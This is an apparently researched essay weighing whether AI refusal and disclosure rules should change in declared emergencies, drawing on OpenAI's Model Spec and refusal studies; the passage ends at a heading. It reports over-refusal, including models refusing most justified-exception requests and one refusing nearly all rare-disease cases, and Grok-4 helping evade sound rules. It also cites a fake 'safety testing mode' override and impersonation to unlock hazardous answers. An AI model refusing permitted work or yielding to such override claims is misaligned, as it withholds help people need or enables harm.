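# Should AI refusal and disclosure policies change during declared public emergencies?

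## What a declared emergency is and which AI policies it could change

Companies that offer AI models decide in advance what those models will answer, using written rules, training and filters. For example, a chatbot will explain how to treat a chemical burn but not how to make a nerve agent. Governments and international bodies can formally declare an emergency when a pandemic, a flood or an attack overwhelms ordinary arrangements. A declaration temporarily releases money, advice or legal powers. Whether it should also change the answers an AI model gives is a newer question, and people disagree about both the direction and the size of any change.

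In this debate, a refusal means that a model does not provide some or all of what a user requests. Disclosure covers the information a model provides and any explanation of what it omits. Omitting a detail and notifying the user is therefore a different disclosure policy from omitting it silently. User-data disclosure is a separate matter, in which a provider gives a user's conversations or account details to the authorities, possibly without involving the model.

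A chemical leak in Toledo, Ohio, is one example. In October 2026, a tank carrying 5,500 gallons of glycidyl methacrylate exploded at a tank-transport site and raised fears of further blasts, according to Associated Press' *Toledo chemical tank explosion triggers evacuations, shelter-in-place orders* (2026). The chemical can burn the eyes, nose, mouth and skin. Officials ordered an evacuation within a mile of the site at about 10:50 p.m. and told people in the next three miles to stay indoors, according to Associated Press' *Evacuations and shelter-in-place orders issued in Toledo, Ohio, after chemical release* (2026).

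Suppose the governor had declared an emergency that night, and a resident two miles from the site, whose eyes were stinging, asked a chatbot whether to leave or stay and what would make another tank there explode. The answer to the first question is safety-critical information, which people need to protect life or health. The second question is harder to handle, because a worried neighbour and a would-be arsonist could ask it in the same words.

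Under unchanged rules, the model explains how to rinse the eyes, points to the order to stay indoors, and says in general terms why heat is dangerous for a tank like that, but declines to explain how to set one off. Looser rules would let it give temperatures and timings, on the grounds that people living beside the site have an unusual need to know. Those details would help the neighbour a little, but they would help an arsonist more. Under stricter rules, the model might only relay the fire department's notice. This would avoid a bad guess about which way the plume is drifting, but might leave somebody with stinging eyes without first-aid advice.

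The declaration in this story establishes that the emergency is real, but not whether the person typing lives two miles away or whether a user who claims to be on the hazardous-materials crew actually is. A policy based only on whether the emergency is real can still go badly wrong about who the user is.

### Who declares emergencies, and what follows in law

The disease declaration with the widest reach is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares it under the International Health Regulations, an agreement with 196 states parties. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and need a coordinated international response. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General found on 17 May 2026 that an Ebola outbreak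 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda met all three tests. Health Policy Watch reported that this was the first time a Director-General had made the decision before the expert committee met.

A PHEIC mostly produces advice. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as those that followed WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and states have no legal duty to follow them. In May, WHO recommended exit screening at airports and limits on travel by people exposed to the virus, and advised other countries to keep their borders open. On disclosure, it asked governments to give the public accurate and relevant information about the outbreak and how to reduce exposure. Amended regulations, in force since September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states, add a higher level called a pandemic emergency, according to the WHO text in allAfrica's *Statement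 of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. The Ebola outbreak did not reach that level.

The United States has several systems for declaring emergencies. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, the president can declare a major disaster or an emergency, usually at a governor's request. A major disaster declaration can provide federal money to repair public infrastructure and help survivors. An emergency declaration covers urgent help to protect lives and property, with aid capped at $5 million, according to USAFacts (2026). FEMA, the federal disaster agency, uses a formula to assess the damage, but the decision is up to the president (Angueira, 2026, *Some communities are enduring unprecedented long waits on federal disaster requests*).

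The US health secretary has a separate power, under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, to determine that a public health emergency exists. The determination allows the secretary, among other things, to support investigations into the cause, treatment or prevention of a disease. It lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it, and Congress must receive written notice within 48 hours, according to the copy of the US Code hosted by CustomsMobile. The president can also declare a national emergency, which makes available nearly 100 statutory powers that have no other precondition. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, thinks this invites abuse.

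In Congo, the health ministry declares outbreaks. According to WHO's Africa office, it declared one on 15 May 2026, the same day that a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus. Two days later, WHO advised Congo and Uganda to activate their national emergency mechanisms under the authority of the head of state, so declaring an outbreak and activating those mechanisms appear to be separate steps.

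None of these declarations alone requires an AI provider to do anything. A provider would change what its models answer only by its own choice or under a further legal order.

### How long declarations last

Most declarations carry a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless someone renews them. Renewals are so common that this date is a poor guide to when an emergency will end. The US health secretary declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency in October 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services extended it for another 90 days in March 2026 (*Renewal of Determination that a Public Health Emergency Exists*, 2026). WHO declared the spread of polio a public health emergency of international concern on 5 May 2014 (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *Public Health Emergency Status*), and its emergency committee met about polio for the 46th time on 30 September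 2026 (TravelHealthPro, *Polio*). The oldest entry in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* concerns Iranian government property. It dates from November 1979, and the president continued it again in November 2025.

Declarations also accumulate. Going by the list kept by ASPR, the preparedness office within HHS, five public health emergencies overlapped in mid-August 2026, if each ran its full 90 days: opioids nationwide, storm damage in Hawaii, two typhoons in Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, and wildfires in Washington state. Under the federal disaster system, USAFacts counted 133 declarations between January and September 2026, 66 of them for fires, compared with an average of 125 for a whole year. FEMA was managing more than 600 open major disaster declarations in March 2025, some almost 20 years old, according to GAO's *Disaster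 Assistance* (2025). These declarations stay open while recovery work continues, whether or not any danger remains.

A policy that relaxed or tightened a rule "whenever an emergency is in force" in the United States would have applied nationwide for more than eight years because of the opioid declaration alone. A workable trigger therefore has to name the hazard and the area, and it probably also needs an end date set by the provider.

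### Late declarations, missing ones and private emergencies

Severe storms struck Hawaii between 10 and 24 March 2026. The governor said on 8 April that the state had received a federal disaster declaration. HHS (2026) determined on 21 April that a public health emergency had existed since 10 March. In September, more than five months after the storms had passed, HHS (2026) renewed that determination. Backdating an emergency can settle who pays for what, but it can't change an answer that a chatbot gave before the determination, such as on 11 March.

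Hawaii's case is not unusual. Angueira reports that presidents took under two weeks on average to grant a governor's request in the 1990s and early 2000s, and about three weeks over the past decade. An Associated Press analysis in September 2025 put the average at more than a month. Some requests are denied. The president twice denied Maryland's request over flooding in May 2025, although FEMA had assessed the damage at more than $33 million. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, lists denials that came after waits of 78, 89 and 108 days. These federal dates overstate the lag a little, since a governor can declare a state emergency without waiting for Washington. But a provider that tied its emergency rules to federal declarations would not have applied them during Maryland's flood.

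Even a quick declaration comes after the emergency has begun. Congo's came on the day of laboratory confirmation, after four health workers had died within four days. When WHO acted two days later, officials had already reported 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and WHO warned that the outbreak could be much larger than detected. By 17 November, Congo had counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The people who most needed accurate information about an unexplained fever in early May needed it before anyone had declared an emergency.

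Some emergencies are never declared. A parent whose child has swallowed drain cleaner needs an answer in seconds, even though no declaration is in force. If a model's ordinary rules fail that parent, the problem is in those rules, and a policy for declared emergencies won't fix it.

### Where a provider can change a model's behaviour

"The model's rules" is shorthand for settings in several places. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) separates safeguards built into the model from automated filters that keep text from reaching the user. A finer division is more useful for emergencies. The times below are rough estimates based on what each change involves, not measurements.

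| Where | What it controls | Rough time to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The model's default judgement about what to refuse and how to explain a refusal | Weeks to months, with safety tests |
| System instructions (text the provider places ahead of a conversation) | Temporary guidance, such as which official page to cite about a named flood | Minutes to write, hours or days to test |
| Input and output filters (separate programs that block a request or a reply) | Hard stops on particular subjects | Hours to adjust a threshold, days or weeks to retrain |
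| Search sources | Which websites the model consults and trusts first | Hours |
| Access tiers | Which users get capabilities that the general public does not | Minutes for users already vetted, weeks to vet new ones |

Providers use training to teach a model general rules, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec. Training is too slow to respond to a chemical plume, but it could prepare a model for emergencies in general. Faster changes are less precise. A new system instruction can reach a very large number of conversations within an hour, but with little testing and at a time when mistakes can do serious harm. It also misses many users, because businesses that build products on a provider's model often write their own system instructions, and a provider can't control a downloadable model once someone is running it on their own computer.

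Another limit of training is that a model learns only from text collected before a cut-off date. A model whose text ended in April 2026 has no information about the Ebola declaration of May unless the provider connects it to search, mentions the declaration in the system instructions, or feeds it official alerts. Without one of these, it has only the user's emergency claim, a statement to a model or provider that an emergency justifies an exception, which may be true or false. Conversely, a model trained on text from 2021 would still treat the COVID-19 emergency as current. Live search largely fixes both problems, since governments publish their declarations, but it can't show that the user is a paramedic.

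Refusal settings also change in ordinary times. Dai and colleagues built a system that, at regular intervals during the summer of 2025, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would, but other changes were unannounced. GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rose substantially in August, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, at about the time that Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing the drugs.

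The link to the news is a guess based on timing, which Dai and colleagues present as a starting point for investigation. The models are also old, and repeating an encyclopedia is different from advising a frightened person. Still, the audit suggests that rules may not stay the same by default. A provider that wants to keep the same rules during a crisis would have to do so deliberately, and outsiders would need a way to check that it had.

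### Five positions

People who want a policy for declared emergencies, or who want none, fall roughly into five camps. Some of the positions can be combined.

- Keep the same rules at all times, because good rules already take circumstances into account and anyone can claim an emergency exception.
- Answer more freely, because over-refusal (refusing a request that ought to have been answered) does the most harm when people need information fast and can't reach a professional.
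- Answer more strictly, because errors and dangerous details do more damage when the public is frightened and services are stretched.
- Leave the public's rules alone and give extra access to verified responders, such as hospital staff and hazardous-materials crews.
- Let governments set the rules while the emergency lasts, because they have the legal authority and often know things that companies do not.

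## The case for keeping the same rules at all times

People who would keep the same rules at all times can point to the resident in Toledo. Someone with stinging eyes needs to know how to rinse them whether or not the governor has declared an emergency, and people splash chemicals on themselves at home every day. A declaration changes some facts in a good answer, such as how far the shelter-in-place zone extends, but a model can look those up under its ordinary rules. A neighbour who asks what would make another tank explode needs only a general answer about heat, on any day of the year. An emergency exception would do little for most honest users. It would mainly help people who want the dangerous details, since they could ask for them by claiming that lives were at stake.

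An emergency declaration also would not help an AI system verify who is asking. It may even help a liar, because a stranger's claim to be on a hazardous-materials crew is more believable when such crews are at work.

That argument goes slightly too far, because an emergency declaration makes it more likely that a question comes from an honest asker. On a normal day, hardly anyone has a pressing reason to ask how a tank of glycidyl methacrylate fails, while during the evacuation hundreds of neighbours might. This is a reason to loosen the rule, but the decision also depends on how much each honest asker gains from the restricted detail and how much damage one dishonest asker could do with it. Neighbours gain almost nothing from knowing the ignition temperature, since they should stay indoors whatever it is. The case for unchanged rules is therefore strong when a dangerous detail is of little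 use to the public, and weaker for information such as drug doses, which can save one person and harm another.

### What OpenAI's rules allowed in October 2025

Whether good rules already allow life-saving answers depends on their content. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* described the February 2025 version as covering every reason the company intended its models to have for refusing a request. OpenAI rewrote the document on 29 October 2026, so the wording of the 2025 versions is current only where the rewrite kept it.

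The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave each rule a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, could override a "root" rule in a conversation. In one example, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should ignore all safety policies, and the model is still supposed to refuse. A message announcing an emergency mode would presumably have failed too. To loosen a root rule during a crisis, OpenAI would have had to rewrite it, but it could override "system" rules with a system message.

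OpenAI committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. This was one of its "red-line principles", which ranked above its detailed rules. OpenAI encouraged businesses that build on its models to do the same but did not require it, so its promise was weaker for someone asking about floodwater in an insurance company's chat window than for someone asking ChatGPT.

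The commitment also limited how far local law could change a model's answers. Models were to follow the law where they operated, but they would still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse requests when the red lines required it. If a government facing an outbreak banned chatbots from discussing how the disease spreads, then on a plain reading the model should still tell a user how to avoid catching it.

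If the law required the model to leave something out, the model had to say so in each response, giving the type of information and the reason without revealing the content. This is a good rule for a crisis, since people who know that something is missing can look elsewhere. But it covered only omissions beyond OpenAI's own limits, and it was a system rule, which OpenAI could in principle have switched off faster than a root rule. However, the red-line principles committed the company to more transparency whenever it significantly changed its models' behaviour through system messages or because of local law, and a temporary emergency policy would surely have counted as such a change.

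OpenAI instructed the model, in a root-level rule, to try to prevent imminent real-world harm when it identified a dangerous situation, and to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong. These instructions can conflict, because useful advice in a dangerous situation could often cause such harm if it were wrong.

*Information hazards.* OpenAI's root-level rules also barred the model from giving detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, including any steps towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When information had both good and bad uses, the model could give neutral facts but not step-by-step instructions or calculations. For instance, it could describe methamphetamine and its dangers but not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even for a historical or informational purpose.

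In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should confirm that the United States regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen. In another, it should refuse to explain how to turn a tiny sample of an unnamed pathogen into a larger one. Both answers still look right during the 2026 Ebola outbreak, because a person nursing a sick relative needs to know about protective gear and fluids, not how to grow the virus.

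The phrase "no 'good cause' exception" comes from a rule about text that users supply. The model could translate, summarise or reformat such text even if it would have refused to write it, because the user already had it. It could not add new forbidden material, however worthy the reason. Permission to transform existing text is useful to emergency responders. A fire officer with a foreign manufacturer's handling sheet could get it translated in seconds, but the model could not fill in a hazardous step that the sheet left out.

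OpenAI also told the model not to let users' arguments change how it interpreted higher-level rules. Its example was a user's plea that "1000s of people will die" if the model does not comply. Pasted text and web pages had no authority by default either, so the model could use an official notice pasted into a chat, real or forged, as information but not as an instruction to set a rule aside. Jailbreak tests measure how well models follow these rules in practice.

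The 2025 text mostly reduced how much the user's identity mattered. OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous, and never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. On milder subjects, a claimed role could change the answer. A user who claimed to be a shopkeeper could get a list of common shoplifting methods, and OpenAI accepted that a thief might read it too. With information hazards, a stated purpose could make the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, but not answer one it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI gave the reason in a note on political persuasion tailored to one person. If the model agreed to persuade users who described themselves and asked for it, anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. In the same way, if the model gave paramedics hazardous information it refused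 to others, anyone could get it by posing as a paramedic.

### What survived the rewrite of October 2026

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the old version in philosophy and in practice. He reports that the red-line principles are unchanged, including the commitment to safety-critical information, the promise of transparency about significant changes, and the ban on helping to create biological or nuclear weapons. The order of authority is also fundamentally the same, and the Spec is still the only source of root rules, so neither a user's plea nor a hurried system message can create an exception at that level.

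The finer wording is less certain to have survived. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still describes minimising harm partly as respecting firm safety boundaries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. A general ban on information hazards almost certainly continues in some form. But the phrase "good cause", the duty to flag legal omissions in every response, and the gas-leak example discussed below are best treated as 2025 text and checked against the new version before being quoted as current policy.

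OpenAI reportedly now explains the purpose of its root rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. Mowshowitz thinks this change is bad but says most of the key elements remain. If a government used an emergency order to suppress useful health advice, a model trained to put more weight on legality might comply sooner. The unchanged red lines are evidence against this concern, so it is more a risk to watch than a known defect.

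Constantin notes that Microsoft, like OpenAI, has its own public AI rulebook, published in September 2026. Neither company's rules bind the other, so "the same rules at all times" can only mean that each company keeps to its own. People in the same flood would still get different answers from different chatbots, as they do in normal times.

### The gas leak

OpenAI illustrated its 2025 rule on imminent harm with a user who smells gas in the kitchen, notices it getting stronger, and asks what to do first. In the answer OpenAI approved, the model says the user "might consider leaving the area immediately" and that ventilating could help if it is safe. It then suggests contacting the emergency services or the gas provider, since it is not a trained professional. In the answer OpenAI rejected, the model is far more definite, telling the user to open the windows, unplug the stove and run to a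 neighbour's house, and if that fails, to try the main gas valve in the basement.

OpenAI was right to reject that answer. It tells the person to do two things in the kitchen before leaving, one of which, pulling out a plug, can make a spark. It then suggests going to the basement of a house that is filling with gas. The approved answer is better because it puts leaving first, but "might consider" is too weak when the building could explode. Leaving is the only part of the advice that isn't in doubt, and a frightened person may read the hedge as making it one option among several.

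A model can be brief and firm without being reckless. It could tell the user to get everyone out now, leave switches and flames alone on the way, and phone for help from outside. This advice is common knowledge, which OpenAI's rule allowed the model to share. The vagueness seems to come from the rule's other instructions to disclaim expertise and avoid being "prescriptive about the solution".

OpenAI did not apply those instructions evenly. In the next example, a stranger is loitering outside the user's home at night, and the approved answer lists immediate steps, starting with calling the emergency services. In another, a user asks whether they are chopping vegetables properly, and OpenAI marks an answer that only recommends consulting professional guidance as a violation, because it amounts to a refusal to help. It's hard to see why someone chopping vegetables should get more direct help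 than someone in a room full of gas.

OpenAI's example shows what one leading company held up as a good answer, though not what ChatGPT tells people who smell gas, since OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. That answer would serve someone in danger rather poorly. This is a problem for the argument that good rules already cover emergencies, because OpenAI gave a timid answer as its example even though its rule allowed a life-saving one.

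An emergency exception wouldn't have helped, though, because no one declares a public emergency over a leak in one kitchen or a child who drinks drain cleaner. Rewriting the example would fix the problem and help people every day of the year. Defenders of constant rules can fairly count this in their favor, provided they accept that rules that apply at all times can still be improved.

### Predictability, testing and pressure

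The broader argument for constant rules is an old one about rules and discretion. A person bound by a rule is more predictable than one with discretion, but less able to fit the decision to the case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company leans towards rules for a chatbot.

Its most relevant point for emergencies is that a model has little information beyond the conversation, which rarely shows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A fire chief who bends a rule at the scene can look at the smoke and at the badge of the person asking, but a chatbot has only a few typed lines, which a liar can type as easily as anyone else. Discretion is less useful when the decision-maker has so little information.

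According to OpenAI, explicit rules also reduce the variation between similar requests and make behaviour easier for users to anticipate. This has some practical value in a disaster. A county planner who tests a chatbot's flood advice in January can plan around it in June only if the rules are still the same. When several thousand people in one town ask whether to leave, it helps if they get roughly the same answer, because they will compare what they were told.

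Constant rules are also easier to test. Alongside the March post, OpenAI released a set of scenarios for checking its models against as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Daily use tests a rule further, because users run into its faults and complain. An emergency rule would sit unused for months and then reach millions of people on a day when mistakes do more harm than usual. A provider could rehearse it, much as hospitals rehearse for mass casualties, which would partly answer this objection. Rehearsals would still miss some problems because, as OpenAI observes, real use contains many odd cases that appear only at scale.

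Allowing exceptions also creates pressure to grant them. If a model may make exceptions for a good enough reason, people will supply reasons, and it will receive the same invented disaster thousands of times. Companies face similar pressure. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution with case law, and argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. A company that reserves the right to relax its rules "in an emergency" has to decide each time whether the event qualifies, and while the opioid declaration remains in effect, someone could always argue that the event does.

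These are arguments rather than measurements, and they come from a company defending its own document. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply with the Spec better than its older ones, but a general improvement is weak evidence about rare situations. The post also lists reasons why behaviour can depart from the text. Training can lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and can never cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in unintended ways. These departures would probably be largest in disasters, which are rare and strange. The unannounced shifts that Dai and colleagues recorded suggest that keeping the text constant doesn't guarantee constant behaviour.

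OpenAI has also moved some way towards relying on judgement. In March it conceded that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America reports that "care", one of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A model that does this will answer a question about drinking water differently in a flooded town, even though its rules are the same. This flexibility makes constant rules more attractive, because they need not produce identical answers, but it also makes the answers less predictable, and predictability was a large part of the appeal of constant rules.

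### When nobody answers the phone

The main objection to constant rules is that people write them with normal times in mind. Many cautious answers end by referring the user to someone else, such as a doctor, a pharmacist, the police or the gas company. That is sensible when the doctor is an hour away. After an earthquake, the phones may be dead and the hospital may be turning people back, in which case advice to consult a professional doesn't help. The approved gas-leak answer has this weakness. It suggests that the user leave and perhaps ventilate, then refers them to a service that might be dealing with two hundred other leaks.

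The 2025 rule against advice that could injure someone if it was wrong has a related flaw. It focuses on the danger of answering, but whether that danger is worth running depends on what happens if the model stays silent, which can be much worse than usual in a disaster. A man whose insulin has sat in a warm house for four days without power has to decide whether to inject it, and either choice could hurt him. A careful answer that states its uncertainties may be the best help he can get. OpenAI also told the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflicted. That is a reasonable tie-breaker for a request about explosives, but a poor one when a person is already in trouble.

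Defenders of constant rules reply that a rule should depend on the user's circumstances rather than on an official declaration. For example, it could tell the AI to give the fullest careful answer it can when the user can't reach professional help in time, and to include the warning signs that would change that answer. This rule would apply after an earthquake, and to a sailor a week from port or a family snowed in on a farm. It would also apply before an emergency was declared, which matters because declarations tend to come late. For most first-aid and survival questions, the provider wouldn't have to check the user's claim, because no one is harmed if someone who lies about the phones being down learns how to store insulin or shut off a valve.

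This reply answers most of the objection, but it depends on the rule-writer having the foresight to include the clause, and OpenAI now acknowledges how hard that is. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, the company warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail where people need it most, "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are of little help with hard cases. Adding a few worked examples in which no ambulance is available would be an easy improvement.

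The model also needs information about whether help is out of reach, and people in trouble don't always provide it. An emergency declaration can help. A model that finds through search that a hurricane has cut off the user's county can ask whether the phones work, or give advice both for when help is available and for when it isn't, without any change to its rules. It should be careful with old information, however, because someone stranded by a flood in March may be able to reach a hospital easily by June. According to the German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under the new Spec models should weigh the benefit of using remembered context against the risk that it is out of date.

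The reply is weakest when believing a false claim could cause serious harm. Suppose a user says that her clinic is flooded, her husband has run out of his opioid medicine, and she has found a different opioid in a neighbour's cabinet. She asks how much of it equals his usual dose. If her story is true, a refusal could leave him in withdrawal or lead her to guess, and a wrong guess could kill him. If it is false, an answer would help someone misuse a dangerous drug. A constant rule has to treat honest and dishonest users alike, so it will sometimes be wrong whether it permits an answer or forbids one. How many honest people lose out depends partly on how often models over-refuse such questions, which researchers can measure. The dilemma exists on ordinary days too, as a defender of constant rules can point out, but a disaster puts many more honest people in her position at once.

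## The case for answering more freely in an emergency

The case for answering more freely starts from the greater harm a refusal does when people have few other sources of help. If a model refuses to answer the woman whose clinic has flooded, she has to look elsewhere. On an ordinary day she could ring a pharmacist and lose ten minutes, but if the pharmacy is under water too, she has to guess.

Most answers are no more dangerous during an emergency than before it. Instructions for splinting a broken arm, for example, are useless to an attacker whether or not there has been an earthquake. If an emergency makes refusing more harmful without making answers more dangerous, a provider that struck the right balance for ordinary days would refuse too much under the same policy.

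This reasoning is sound for misuse but weaker for mistakes. The doctor who could have answered the question could also have caught a chatbot's error. Someone who takes a wrong dose normally ends up in an emergency department, and if the department is closed, a wrong answer, like a refusal, does more harm. So the argument depends on how often models are right as well as how often they refuse.

The argument also applies to fewer disasters than it seems to. Most chatbots run on distant servers, so a storm that disables the phone network usually cuts off access to the chatbot too. The argument matters most where the internet still works but the hospital is full or the helpline is jammed, and for small models that run on the phone.

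### Crisis standards of care

Medicine already has a procedure for changing what counts as acceptable care when resources run out. Under crisis standards of care, a US state formally declares that a catastrophe has forced a substantial and lasting change in the care hospitals can deliver. The Institute of Medicine's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009) described how states could implement these standards.

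Hospitals reach that point in stages. *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (2021) describes a scale from conventional through contingency to crisis care. A hospital's place on the scale depends on how patients' needs compare with the available space, staff, supplies and equipment. In contingency care, a hospital might treat patients in a recovery room and still give them roughly the usual care. In crisis care, the hospital can no longer provide that level of care, and some patients get less than they need.

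The triggers are mostly shortages. According to *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, a review of state plans, Arizona's plan covers shortages of masks, medicines and treatment sites, as well as staff shortages when workers are ill, have families to look after or are reluctant to come in. Colorado has a ten-step process in which local triggers help officials decide when to ask the governor for a declaration. In Minnesota, the emergency management agency coordinates the response and the health department leads on technical matters. Most plans use a scoring system to decide who gets a ventilator or an intensive care bed.

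Planners have also considered how to limit the change. *Process of Development of a County-wide Crisis Care Plan* describes a plan for Riverside County, California, that would apply only in extraordinary circumstances, for the shortest period possible, and only to resources in short supply. A September 2026 review, *Integrating Primary Health Care into Flexible Surge Capacity*, proposes a graded sequence that ends with a stand-down and a return to routine services, but it found no validated threshold for starting it.

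Official crisis declarations don't always match conditions in hospitals. In *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, a Minnesota clinician said of the COVID-19 pandemic, "Almost nobody has been in [an official] crisis, but we've been in crisis." An Idaho clinician recalled that the intensive care doctors thought a statewide declaration was due, but administrators disagreed.

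An AI provider could relax its restrictions during a particular shortage in a particular place, whether or not anyone had declared an emergency. For example, if the pharmacies in one county were shut, its model could tell people there more about storing medicines and making them last. Its answers on other subjects would stay the same, and it would return to its usual policy when the pharmacies reopened.

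The analogy fails in several ways, though. Hospitals adopt crisis standards because they must choose who goes without, but a chatbot's answers aren't scarce. Crisis standards also loosen the rules for licensed clinicians who can examine the patient, which supports trusted access for hospital staff better than it supports telling the public more. The declaration brings legal powers and protections for health workers, but a chatbot's provider can't assume these cover a bad answer. Finally, a hospital can return to its usual standards once the ventilators arrive, but nobody can recall dangerous instructions after a model has given them out.

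### How models treat justified exceptions

A special policy would add little if models already made sensible exceptions. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models can tell rules that deserve compliance from rules that don't. They used a model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, then screened them with automated checks and human review. Some of the rules were fair and served as a control group. In the other cases, the body that made the rule had no right to make it, the rule was unjust, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the rule was sound but the user had a compelling reason to break it in that case.

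They put these requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. A separate AI judge, which did not know which model had written each response, decided whether the response would enable the user to do what they had asked about. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them.

The models refused 75.4% of the requests in which the rule no longer deserved compliance. More than half of those requests called for knowledge that could do harm elsewhere, such as how to defeat a lock, but the models also refused 59.6% of the rest. The judge found that in over half of all refusals the model discussed why the rule might not deserve compliance, but the human reviewers thought the judge gave models too much credit for such discussion.

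When the user had a good reason for an exception, models helped 22.7% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the four kinds of defect. This kind includes urgency, and its defining examples include a traveller who climbs through a friend's window to fetch a passport two hours before a flight and a hiker who crosses private farmland because a flood has washed out the trail. But it has 13 subtypes, among them conscientious objection and crossing an empty street at 2 a.m., and the appendix gives no separate rate for urgency. So the 22.7% doesn't show whether models help with urgent requests more or less often than with other exceptions.

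The study also left out some of the cases most like a disaster. Its screening rejected scenarios in which the user had no connectivity or only seconds to act, since that person could hardly consult a chatbot. The study is also about rule-breaking rather than disaster advice, and a model that won't explain how to loop a security camera may still explain how to make floodwater safe. Pattison and colleagues also counted a response as a refusal if it offered only lawful alternatives, though some of those alternatives would be useful to a person in trouble.

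The differences between models matter more for emergency policy than the average does. The table shows how often five of them helped.

| Model | Justified exceptions | All rules that had lost their claim | Rules that deserved compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | 54.5% | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| Grok-4-fast | 42.6% | 41.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6% | 38.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.1% | 33.1% | 2.9% |
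| GPT-5.4 (thinking) | 4.5% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Grok-4 was the most helpful model, but it was also by far the most willing to help people evade rules that deserved compliance. It helped with 61.4% of those requests, excluding dual-use cases. A provider that simply made its model refuse less during an emergency could easily get the same result. Grok-4-fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at distinguishing rules that deserved compliance from rules that didn't, which suggests that a model can help more without becoming less discerning. In *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter about the study, Pattison and Lazar concede that specifying the right rules in advance is much harder than condemning the failures.

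### How often models refuse medical questions

Flat refusals are much rarer when people ask about health. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, which suggests that people in disasters outside rich countries may be refused slightly more often. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers to medical questions, though some of the questions were potentially hazardous. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) gave 20 models 610 mental-health conversations, and only Claude Opus 5 (1.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (0.5%) refused any.

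These counts miss much over-refusal. *HealMed* recorded a refusal only when the model declined outright and gave no substantive information, so a response as overcautious as the one in OpenAI's gas-leak example would not have counted as a refusal.

Claude Fable 5 was a large exception on other material. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave it eight sets of biomedical questions for *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. It refused no questions in two sets and between 8.0% and 99.4% in the other six. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. On a medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions, mostly on basic science. Of the questions it didn't get right, 83.3% were answered correctly by all three other models.

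The model's worst result was on a test of rare-disease diagnosis, where it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The refusals were concentrated among inherited metabolic disorders in children, while the few answered cases that Okonkwo and colleagues reviewed were mostly autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood. Most of the refusals were empty responses, so a filter probably blocked the requests before the model wrote anything. The prompts were exam questions and case lists rather than real requests for help, but a doctor cut off by a flood with a sick newborn might well send something similar.

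### Safety-critical information

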